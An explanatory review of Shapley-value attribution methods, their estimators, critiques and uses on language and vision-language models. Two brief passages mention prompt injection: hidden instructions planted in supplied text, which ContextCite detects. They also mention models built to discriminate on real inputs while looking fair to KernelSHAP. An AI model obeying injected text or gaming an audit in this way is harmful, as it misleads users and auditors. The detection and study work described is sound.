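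*PolySHAP* (2026) adds joint effects of several parts to KernelSHAP's linear model. This makes the estimates more accurate but quickly becomes slow. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps only the joint effects that can influence the Shapley values and appear large. In their comparison of 11 estimators on eight tasks, with about 100 runs per part, OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, followed by regression-adjusted sampling with 2.6. On crime data with 101 features, OddSHAP's mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for regression-adjusted sampling, 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for permutation sampling. Regression-adjusted sampling was slightly better than OddSHAP on a language model with 14 input parts and a vision transformer with 16.

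All these tests measure how close an estimate is to the exact Shapley values for a chosen v. If the grey patches in an image mislead the classifier, the exact values will be misleading too, and a better estimator will reach them sooner.

### Marginal and conditional removal

SHAP fills the gaps with values from data, and there are two main ways to choose them. *Marginal removal* draws the missing values from the dataset without regard to the values that remain. *Conditional removal* draws them only from cases that match the remaining values:

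marginal: v(S) = average of f over the missing values in all rows

conditional: v(S) = average of f over the rows that agree with x on S

Papers also call them interventional and observational. They give the same result when the columns are independent, but otherwise they can differ even for a very simple model.

Suppose a table records the same yes-or-no answer twice, as x₁ and x₂, with 1 for yes and −1 for no, and both answers are equally common. The model returns x₁ and never uses x₂. The scores below are for a person who answered yes.

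| Columns known | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal removal samples x₁ independently of x₂, so the average output stays at 0 when only x₂ is known. With conditional removal, x₂ determines x₁. The Shapley values are therefore (1, 0) for marginal removal and (0.5, 0.5) for conditional removal.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a version of this example to argue for marginal removal. They consider it a mistake to give credit to a column that the model ignores. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so an input's effect should be measured by setting it by hand and leaving the other inputs unchanged. Setting x₂ by hand does not change x₁, even though the two always agree in the data. This holds however the columns affect each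 other in the outside world, because the question is only what the program does with the numbers it receives.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP computes marginal ones, on the simplifying assumption that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues concluded that marginal averages were the correct definition all along, and wanted to discourage others from trying to improve the software by bringing it closer to the original one.

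Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had done just that. They warned that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and extended KernelSHAP to handle dependent columns. As Sarpong and Commey summarise their position, marginal removal tests the model at points where there are no data, which can give strongly correlated columns implausibly large values. In the yes-or-no example, when only x₂ is known, x₁ and x₂ disagree in half of the rows that marginal removal creates, which never happens in reality. Aas and colleagues' method came closer to the "true" Shapley values in their experiments, but they took the conditional values as the true ones, so this result doesn't show which kind a user should want.

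Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model, which calls for marginal values, or true to the data, which calls for conditional values. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from health survey data, without using body mass index. Marginal removal gave the index a value of 0, but conditional removal gave it a share of the credit because it is correlated with columns the model does use. Crediting an unused column is a fault if the aim is to describe the model, but it could help an auditor find out whether a model relies indirectly on a sensitive column that its developers left out.

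They then tried both kinds on two practical tasks. The first used a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the columns by Shapley value, replaced them one after another with their averages, and recorded how quickly the predicted risk fell. Marginal values worked far better. But the model was a logistic regression, whose raw score is linear, and for a linear score the marginal value of a column is

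φᵢ = βᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

where βᵢ is the column's coefficient. This is exactly how much the score changes when the column is set to its average, so marginal removal was bound to win. The test does show that conditional values can send an applicant after columns that have no effect on the decision.

For the other task, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick only one gene from a correlated group. More of the 40 genes could be identified with conditional values than with marginal values, because conditional values spread the credit over the group. They also found that training a model to spread its weights over correlated genes made even the marginal values reflect the correlations better. Someone interested in biology can therefore change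 the model instead of the method of removal.

Being *true to the model* is the more natural aim for a method that treats the model as a black box. Conditional removal also has a practical drawback. It requires estimating how the columns depend on one another for every set of known columns, which amounts to building a separate model of the data. Errors in that model would appear in the explanation of the original one.

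Some papers take intermediate positions. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends marginal removal for recreating a model's decision boundary, where impossible cases such as teenage grandmothers may not matter, and conditional removal where such cases would cause problems. For questions about causes in the world, it recommends filling in the removed features according to a causal model of the data. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring the importance of several features together needs causal context. Sarpong and Commey describe a compromise that restricts marginal removal to combinations that are plausible given the data.

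### Does an average over orders answer the user's question?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, see a problem with either way of removing features. Marginal removal makes the explanation depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. They cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on KernelSHAP's artificial ones, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

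A different problem with conditional removal is that the values depend on how many columns the user includes. Suppose that a model multiplies two independent columns, A and B, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that both are 1. The output is 1, but the average output is 0 when only one column is known, so each column gets 1/2. If we add a column C that exactly copies B, the model's behaviour on real data stays the same, but A's value rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. If B were a sensitive column such as sex, two audits of the same model could reach different conclusions about that column if only one included the copy.

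Other objections apply to both kinds of removal. The classical proof that the Shapley value is unique assumes additivity, which means that adding two games adds their Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues accept that this suits linear models but see little reason to assume it for others. Their example is a model that multiplies independent columns, each with an average of 0. Every column gets an equal share of the output, even if one is 10 and another is 0.2. The equal split is correct in one sense, because the average output is 0 unless every column is known, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know which column to change.

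Shapley values are also a poor guide to which way to change an input. In another of their examples, a model with one input computes 2 − (x − 1)², and x is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x gets a Shapley value of +2. An output of 2 is the maximum, and raising x to 2 would lower it to 1, but a person might take the +2 to mean that a higher x would raise the output further. The Shapley value is based on a comparison with the average output, when the user wanted a comparison with the output at nearby values of x.

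Chen and colleagues replied to the objection about removal that having two versions of v(S) is not a fatal flaw, since each can be used to answer a meaningful question. This is persuasive as long as the user knows which version the software computes. The reply does not address the points about multiplication and direction, which arise even when all the columns are independent. Kumar and colleagues themselves accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

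### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and *irrelevant* otherwise. For the dog, the minimal sufficient sets are the head alone and the body with the tail, so only the grass is irrelevant, which is consistent with its Shapley value of 0.

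The two notions do not always agree. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a classifier with four inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns 1 only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. The case to explain is (0, 0, 0, 0), where the output is 0. Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees this output whatever the value of x₁, so x₁ is irrelevant. Changing any one of the other three to 1 would change the output.

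To compute the Shapley values, let v(S) be the average output when the inputs in S are fixed at 0 and the rest take all their possible values. Three of the 16 possible inputs give 1, so v(∅) = 3/16. Fixing x₁ at 0 raises the average to 3/8. Adding x₁ to a set that contains one or two of the other inputs raises the average by 1/4, and adding it to all three changes nothing. The weighted average is

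φ₁ = (1/4)(3/16) + 6 · (1/12)(1/4) + (1/4)(0) = 0.172

The relevant inputs each get −0.120. The four values add up to −3/16, the difference between the output and the average, as they should. But the input that could not have affected this prediction has the largest absolute value.

One defence of these Shapley values relies on their signs. When x₁ is 1, the output is always 0, so learning that x₁ is 0 makes an output of 1 more likely. The positive value of x₁ reflects this evidence for an output that did not occur, and the negative values reflect the evidence that outweighed it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because an irrelevant input can also outrank a relevant one with the same sign. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs, with 16 cases for each function.

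| Problem | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant input has a value of 0 | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one with the same sign | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| An irrelevant input outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

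The defence based on signs fails in about 1% of the cases. That is enough to refute a general claim that Shapley values respect relevance, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. The 1% figure is not an estimate of how often the problem affects trained models, because most of the 65,534 functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, and the calculation treats every input as equally likely.

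The dispute is largely about what "importance" means. Relevance concerns which features guarantee a prediction, while these Shapley values measure how features move the average output. A user who reads a high SHAP value as "this prediction depended on x₁", rather than as a statement about averages, makes the mistake that Huang and Marques-Silva describe.

One possible remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes v(S). Huang and Marques-Silva mention proposals to combine Shapley values with sufficient sets. In the simplest version, v(S) is 1 if fixing S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-input case, S must contain x₂, x₃ and x₄ to guarantee the prediction, so each of them gets 1/3 and x₁ gets 0. For the dog, the head gets 2/3, the body and tail get 1/6 each and the grass gets 0, in the same proportions as before.

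A guarantee is hard to verify because it covers every possible completion of the input. A user who can only query the model may find a counterexample by sampling, but cannot prove that none exists unless there are few enough inputs to try them all. Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that no definition that respects relevance is likely to allow fast exact computation, even for a class of logical circuits on which the usual Shapley values are quick to compute. Their own alternative score, based on listing all the smallest sufficient sets, is also hard to compute for complex models.

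### Interaction scores

The dog's Shapley values of 0.6, 0.15 and 0.15 do not show that the body and tail count only together. This information is present in the scores v(S), and a different calculation can recover it. Start with the effect of each part alone. For each pair, take its score and subtract the effects of its members. For each larger set, subtract the effects of all the smaller sets inside it. What remains is the set's own joint effect. For the dog, with v(∅) = 0, this gives:

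| Set | Joint effect |
|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 |
| Body | 0 |
| Tail | 0 |
| Head and body | 0 |
| Head and tail | 0 |
| Body and tail | 0.9 |
| Head, body and tail | −0.9 |

The 0.9 for the body and tail comes from the second route to "dog". The −0.9 for all three parts cancels one of the two 0.9s when both routes are available, since either route is enough. Together, the joint effects reproduce the classifier exactly.

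A Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the parts involved. Fumagalli and colleagues use this formula to calculate the values from a fitted model. The head gets 0.9 − 0.9/3 = 0.6, and the body gets 0.9/2 − 0.9/3 = 0.15. The equal division hides the interactions. It also explains the Shapley values for the model that multiplies its columns, because that model's whole output is a single joint effect, split equally among all the columns.

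With many parts there are too many joint effects to list, so a *Shapley interaction score* summarises them for each pair. For parts i and j, it averages the quantity

v(S and i and j) − v(S and i) − v(S and j) + v(S)

over the sets S that contain neither part, again giving every set size the same total weight. The quantity is positive if the two parts add more together than separately, and negative if one makes the other less necessary. For the body and tail, it is 0.9 when the head is hidden and 0 when the head is visible, so their score is 0.45. The head and body score −0.45, as do the head and tail. The signs distinguish parts that need each other from parts that can replace each other.

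In Lundberg and Lee's example of the sick patient, a fever or a cough alone would give a sickness score of 5, but both together give only 2. Each symptom has a Shapley value of 1, the same as if their effects were small and simply added up. The interaction score of 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8 shows how far the combined effect falls below the sum of the separate effects.

The pairwise scores are still averages. The 0.45 for the body and tail averages a strong interaction with no interaction, and a user would need the scores for triples to learn that the interaction depends on the head. Interaction scores depend on the choice of v(S) as much as Shapley values do. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes what single Shapley values leave unexplained under each kind of removal. With marginal removal, the remainder comes from interactions inside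 the model, such as the product in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. With conditional removal, it also reflects dependence between the columns, so an apparent interaction may come from the data even if the model only adds its inputs.

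## Applying the methods to language models

Many of the most capable language models run on their owners' servers, and outsiders can only send a prompt and read the reply. Perturbation-based methods still work, since anyone can remove a passage from the prompt and ask again. But they are harder to apply than with the dog classifier, because a language model outputs text instead of a number and may produce different text each time it gets the same prompt.

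### Parts, removal and the score

A part can be any stretch of the prompt, such as a word, a sentence, a retrieved document or an instruction. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) scored whole components of a prompt. They gave two open models the sum "3+2=" after one of seven instructions, or none, and any subset of a fixed set of ten solved examples, five of which were wrong. This makes 8 × 2^10 = 8,192 prompts, few enough to run them all. A regression on the individual components explained 72% of the variation in the score for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Wrong examples hindered both models, but correct ones did not always help.

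Deleting a whole document leaves a shorter but otherwise ordinary prompt, which is less likely to be off-distribution than a half-greyed photograph. Deleting a sentence is riskier, because the next one may begin with an "It" that no longer refers to anything. Many programs replace single words with a blank token, while *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) substitutes neutral phrases. One example uses FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. The model scored the neutral sentence "The company reported financial statement for this year" at −0.04 and the original, "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter", at 0.94. The Shapley values divide this increase into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

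If the interface gives probabilities, the user can keep the original answer fixed and compute how likely the model would have been to write it from a reduced prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so for an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ the score is

v(S) = log p(y₁ | S) + log p(y₂ | S, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | S, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

To explain a single sentence of the answer, the user adds up only that sentence's terms. Computing the whole sum takes one forward pass because the answer is already known, whereas generating a new 100-token answer takes about 100 passes.

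Many interfaces return only text, so the model writes a new answer for every reduced prompt, and v(S) is the similarity between that answer and the original. The result depends on how similarity is measured. "The museum closes at five" and "The museum closes at six" share four of their five words, so a measure based on shared words would rate them as similar even though the answer has changed. If the task has a known correct answer, v(S) can be 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one.

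Scores based on new answers are noisy, because a language model normally draws each token at random from its probabilities. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time with a certain sentence in the prompt and 60% of the time without it. Measuring this difference of 0.1 with a typical error of 0.05 takes about 180 answers to each version. Attribution methods compare hundreds of versions and often run each only once, so much of the noise ends up in the scores. Setting the *temperature* to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, removes most of the randomness but also hides any change too small to alter that choice. The log-probability of a fixed answer can be computed without random sampling and still reflects these small changes.

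### A question with three passages

Suppose a user asks a language model which country a museum's architect was born in, and a search program adds three passages to the prompt. Passages A and B both name the architect, and passage C gives her country of birth. The model answers correctly with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains C and at least one of A and B, and with probability 0.1 otherwise.

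| Passage | Score from removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.133 |
| B | 0 | 0.133 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.533 |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing because the other is still there. A user who deleted both zero-scoring passages to shorten the prompt would lose the answer. Shapley values avoid this problem by giving both passages scores above 0. When the passages are added one at a time, C raises the probability by 0.8 in the four orders where it does not come first, and A does so only in the order C, A, B.

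The interaction score shows that the prompt needs only one of A and B, which the Shapley values alone do not. The score is −0.4 for A and B, which can replace each other, and 0.4 for A and C, which need each other. Computing all these numbers takes eight runs of the model. Trying every selection is impossible for a long article, so the methods below use a small sample of selections.

### ContextCite

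*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the parts of a supplied text that led a model to write a particular statement. Citations requested from the model, by contrast, are supposed to support the statement. If the model makes an error because it misread a sentence, ContextCite is designed to find that sentence, even though the sentence does not support the error.

The method is close to LIME:

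1. Draw random selections of sentences, keeping each with probability one half.
2. Delete the other sentences and compute the probability p of the original statement.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better than a probability.
4. Fit a linear formula with Lasso, the penalised regression that LIME uses to select parts. The coefficients are the scores.

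In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to estimate the effects of the 98 sentences in a text. Ordinary regression cannot determine 98 coefficients from 32 runs, but Lasso can approximate them well if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this condition on news summaries and question answering, and found that few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed.

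The penalty can remove redundant evidence from the explanation. In the museum example, an unpenalised fit to all eight selections gives A and B each a third of C's coefficient. A penalty just strong enough to remove A would therefore remove B too, and the user would again see only C.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 runs, it matched or beat scores based on gradients, attention weights and similarity of meaning, as well as the method of removing one sentence at a time, which needs a run for every sentence. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so access to a model's internals did not guarantee a better explanation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) used the same linear framework as the starting point for another attention-based method.

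The scores also had practical uses. Giving Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences improved its answers on two question-answering datasets and helped it judge whether its own answers were correct. In another test, the researchers hid instructions in the supplied text to take control of the reply, an attack called *prompt injection*. ContextCite measures how much each part of the text affects the answer, and it ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of attacks that had a strong effect.

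### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores the words of a prompt using only the model's replies. It makes one reduced prompt for each word by leaving that word out, adds a random sample of other word combinations, and runs the model on all of them. It then compares each reply with the reply to the full prompt by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. A word's score is the average similarity when the word is in the prompt minus the average when it is missing.

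With uniformly drawn combinations, this difference estimates the Banzhaf value, as LIME does with equal weights. It does not estimate a Shapley value, despite the method's name. If the user skips the random combinations to save money, the method ranks words the same way as removing one word at a time, so redundant words get low scores.

The user sets the size of the sample as a fraction of all possible combinations, so the number of answers the model has to generate roughly doubles with every extra word. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that extra combinations improved accuracy once the fraction reached about 0.4. At that fraction, a prompt of 10 words needs about 400 answers and one of 20 words needs over 400,000.

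To test TokenSHAP's scores, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these ranked below the real words. The average gap between real and inserted words was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked a language model to judge each word's importance. Random scores produced a gap of 0.017, although one would expect it to be near zero, so the test is weak evidence for the method. They also acknowledge that scores may vary slightly between runs.

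### MExGen

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents MExGen, a program that reduces the number of model runs by scoring large parts of a text before small ones. It first scores sentences, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores these together with the remaining sentences. For a text of 30 sentences with 20 words each, at ten runs per part, scoring every word would take 6,000 runs. Splitting only the top sentence would take 790, with 300 runs to score the sentences and 490 to score the top sentence's 20 words together with the other 29 sentences.

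MExGen can use several scoring algorithms whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of parts. C-LIME, for example, fits a linear formula like LIME but removes only a few parts at a time, so that the altered texts stay close to the original. L-SHAP computes Shapley-style averages but removes only neighbouring parts together. These restrictions can make both methods underrate redundant evidence. If passages A and B were pages apart, L-SHAP would never remove both at once, so each would score 0.

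The researchers compared these algorithms with PartitionSHAP, the standard method for text in the SHAP software. They removed the highest-scoring parts of each text, up to a fifth of its tokens, and measured how much the output changed.

| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | One part at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
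| News summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| News summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

Higher values are better. C-LIME was best or tied for best in four of the five rows. Removing one part at a time within MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in three rows, so the choice of parts seems to matter about as much as the algorithm.

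Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared ways of turning text into a number. They recommend log-probability when it is available, because explanations based on it held up best when judged by other measures. When it isn't available, the closest substitute was BERTScore, which uses a small language model to match words by meaning. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people thought the BERTScore explanations were faithful than the log-probability ones. The survey measured how convincing the explanations looked, which the researchers note is not the same as fidelity.

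The program is still in use. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applied it to three open models to compare attributions with the reasons that models write for their own answers. The paper scored sentences first, then the words of the top-ranked sentence.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

The methods so far give each part one number, which hides interactions such as the one between "never" and "fails" in the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for such combinations directly. An input with 100 parts has about 79 million sets of up to five parts, too many to test one by one.

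SPEX writes the score as a sum with one term for each set T of parts:

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^(number of parts of T that are in S)

This is a Fourier transform for masks. A large coefficient F(T) means that the output depends jointly on the parts in T. For the museum question, at most eight coefficients are nonzero. Adding 97 irrelevant passages would raise the number of possible coefficients to 2^100 but still leave at most eight nonzero, which is the kind of sparsity SPEX relies on.

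The program chooses its masks so that the coefficients fall into groups, and it can calculate only the sum of each group from the model's outputs. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one of them. To identify a large coefficient, the program repeats the runs with certain parts switched from kept to removed or the reverse. Each switch flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which parts are in T. The program can therefore work out the members of T from the pattern of signs. It uses an algorithm for correcting errors in noisy radio and data signals, which can recover T even when some signs are wrong.

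The number of runs SPEX needs grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, so going from 100 parts to 1,000 takes about 50% more runs. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the output for randomly masked text up to 20% better than methods that score single parts. On a dataset of questions that require several facts, the sets of parts it found also agreed with the sentences people had marked as necessary.

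The drawback is the number of runs needed at the start, about 20,000 for 100 parts. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this number about tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a set of parts has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. In 20 examples each of judging film reviews and matching captions to images, more than 80% of the subsets with one part fewer also had coefficients among the largest. The museum question has the same structure, since the coefficients for A, B and C together, for every pair and for every single passage are all non-zero.

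Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, fits a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees without further runs. In tests, it predicted masked outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than Lasso on single parts. These tests used 2 to 8 times d · log₂ d runs for d parts, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 parts. Lasso stopped improving as the number of runs grew because its formula has no terms for interactions between parts.

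The trees do worse when a large set matters but its subsets do not. Butler and colleagues also note that interactions are harder to read than single scores. They needed about 200 coefficients to keep the trees' accuracy, far more than the five or ten items in a typical LIME explanation.

### Do vision-language models look at the image?

A vision-language model may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana that is visibly not yellow. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang et al., 2026) uses Shapley values to measure this tendency. The parts are the tokens of the question and patches of the image. The value v(S) measures how much closer the parts in S bring the model's answer probabilities to those it gives from the text alone. A part with a positive Shapley value therefore moves the model towards the answer it would give without the image. The overall bias score is the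 average Shapley value of the question tokens, reduced when the average for the image patches is negative.

Nine models were tested on pictures that contradict common sense, giving 7,578 answers in total. Among the tenth of answers with the lowest bias scores, 96% were correct, compared with 15% among the tenth with the highest. The rank correlation between bias and correctness was −0.568. Unlike an ordinary accuracy test, the bias score doesn't require the correct answers. The values behind it also show which words and image regions influenced the model's answer in either direction, whereas an accuracy test counts errors without explaining them.

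Part of the correlation follows from the design, because the text-only answer is usually wrong on these pictures. Just comparing the model's answers with and without the image would reveal many of the failures. The score separated one model's right and wrong answers much less well on two sets of ordinary photographs. A wrong answer had a higher score than a right one about 63% to 64% of the time, compared with 84% for the pooled answers to the unusual pictures.

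A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the score captures a real cause of errors. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained eight models on other images with a penalty on the bias score. Accuracy on the unusual pictures was on average 4.5 percentage points higher than after the same training without the penalty, and seven of the eight models improved. They also searched for instructions that lowered the score, and these corrected 113 of 374 wrong answers from one model. Because there were only two possible answers, any change to a wrong answer corrected it, so this figure does not show how many right answers the search would make wrong.

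KernelSHAP took 1,500 model runs and 23 seconds per question. A separate network trained to predict the SHAP values took 0.13 seconds, but it takes the model's internal states as input, so it cannot explain a model available only through an interface.

### Adjectives in prompts

In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) asked whether some adjectives reliably make a model answer better. He drew 100 common adjectives at random and added different selections of them to each of 285 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0. KernelSHAP used 200 selections per question, or 57,000 queries for each of five models.

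Rankings of the adjectives by impact barely correlated between models from different developers. For example, the correlation was 0.12 between phi-3 and Llama-3-70b and −0.04 between deepseek-r1 and o3. It was higher, at 0.44, between two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-4o-mini. Testing one adjective in one prompt could not have shown how little one model's results apply to another.

However, the same model's rankings on two different benchmarks also had correlations of only 0.002 and 0.019. Malmqvist concludes that influential words depend on the task as well as the model. Noise could produce the same pattern, because estimating 100 effects per question from 200 right-or-wrong answers leaves large errors. For phi-3, the top ten adjectives accounted for 13% of the total impact, compared with 10% if all the adjectives had equal impact. Repeating the experiment on the same questions with new selections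 of adjectives would show how much of each ranking is stable. Many of the selections also contained far more adjectives than anyone would put in a real prompt.

A follow-up with only five adjectives per model gave better estimates, because 100 selections are more than enough to cover all 32 combinations. Moving the instruction to the end of the prompt often strengthened its effect. For example, Llama-3-70b's score for "sarcastic" went from −0.072 to −0.255. Asking the model to play an expert with the given quality reversed the sign of the score in more than a third of the 25 cases, though the reversed scores were all within 0.05 of zero.

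### Steps in an agent's instructions

AI agents often work from a *skill*, a written procedure for a task such as filling in a job-offer letter. Testing the whole skill gives a success rate but does not show which steps produce it. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps and ran the agent with every possible selection of steps, which gave 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions. They tested each version on three cases at temperature 0.

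Removing one step at a time gave many steps exactly the same score, because with three test cases the success rate can change only by thirds. A Shapley value averages hundreds of such changes, so it can give these steps different scores. Removing the steps with the highest Shapley values also lowered the success rate fastest, but this test favours the Shapley values because it averaged over the same versions used to compute them.

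The useful steps tended to link a situation to an action. One of the best, with a value of 0.116, was a piece of code in a scheduling skill that specified when the agent should consider moving a job to another machine. A sentence explaining why a Word document splits its placeholders was correct but gave the agent nothing to do, and it scored −0.019. That value is so close to zero, and based on so few test cases (three), that it justifies trying to delete the sentence but doesn't prove the sentence does harm. Liu and colleagues recommend running the skill again after any such edit.

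Their more efficient estimator chooses each new version to differ by one step from as many already tested versions as possible, because every such pair gives another measurement of a step's effect. It used at most 243 to 363 versions per skill and came closer to the exact values than the other estimators they tried. Even exact values are hard to interpret when each step needs the previous step's output, because removing any step then stops the whole procedure. A routine step can therefore score as highly as one that contains the expertise.

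## How explanations are tested

Nobody knows the true importance of each part of the input to a trained model, so an attribution cannot be checked against it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew it would not need an explanation method. Most tests therefore perturb the input again, removing parts in the order that the explanation ranks them, and record how the output changes. Deletion and insertion, the tests introduced with RISE, both work this way.

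These tests require the same decisions as the explanations do: how to divide the input, what to replace the removed parts with and which output to record. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) argues that faithfulness measures can themselves be regarded as explanation methods. On that view, a high score shows that two explanation methods agree, but both may be wrong in the same way.

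The paper focuses mainly on *suppressors*, inputs that carry no information about the answer by themselves but help the model correct another input. Suppose a model estimates a patient's fever by subtracting the effect of room temperature from a thermometer reading. Room temperature carries no information about the patient, but removing it changes the output, so an explanation that marks it as important scores higher on a removal test. That result is right for someone who wants to know what the model uses, but misleading for someone who wants to know what indicates a fever.

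### When the test and the explanation share a filling

A model with two pixels shows how the replacement value can determine which explanation scores better. Let the output be 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Filling | Drop when pixel 1 goes | Drop when pixel 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Grey (0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Occlusion with black ranks pixel 1 first, and occlusion with grey ranks pixel 2 first. A deletion test can fill the deleted pixels with either colour, and the explanation made with that colour scores better because its ranking makes the output fall faster. Both explanations describe the model correctly, but one measures the effect of turning pixels black and the other measures the effect of turning them grey.

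Picard and colleagues proved that for any linear model, RISE and occlusion give the best possible rankings on deletion and insertion when pixels are filled with zero. If the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, their original values no longer matter. Only the model's weights do, and plain gradients measure those directly.

They found the same sensitivity in a real network, ResNet50. When they ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion ranking was steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Insertion may therefore mostly reward methods that quickly restore an image the network can handle.

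Generated fillings, however, can hide differences between explanations. In one of Picard and colleagues' examples, one explanation selected random pixels and another selected structured regions. An image generator restored much the same content in both cases, so the two explanations got identical deletion scores.

### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, combined two removal tests to reduce this dependence on the filling. One test removes the most important parts first, and a good explanation gives a small area under the curve. The other removes the least important parts first, and a good explanation gives a large area. The *symmetric relevance gain* is the difference:

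gain = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

For RISE's ranking of the dog's parts, the two areas are about 0.79 and 0.34, so the gain is 0.45. A random order averages about 0.54 in both tests, so its expected gain is 0.

Let R be the area for the random order. Since areas lie between 0 and 1, an explanation can improve on the random order by at most R when the most important parts go first, and by at most 1 − R when the least important go first. If a filling quickly confuses the network, R is small and the first test can hardly separate good explanations from bad ones. The combined measure avoids this problem because the two limits always add up to 1, so its range is the same for every filling.

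Blücher and colleagues ranked several white-box methods in 40 versions of the test, which combined five ways of filling in removed parts, four superpixel counts and two trained ResNet-50 models. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important parts first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. They note that someone who wanted a particular method to win could choose a version that favoured it. Symmetric relevance gain reduced the number of rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements concerned neighbouring or low-ranked methods.

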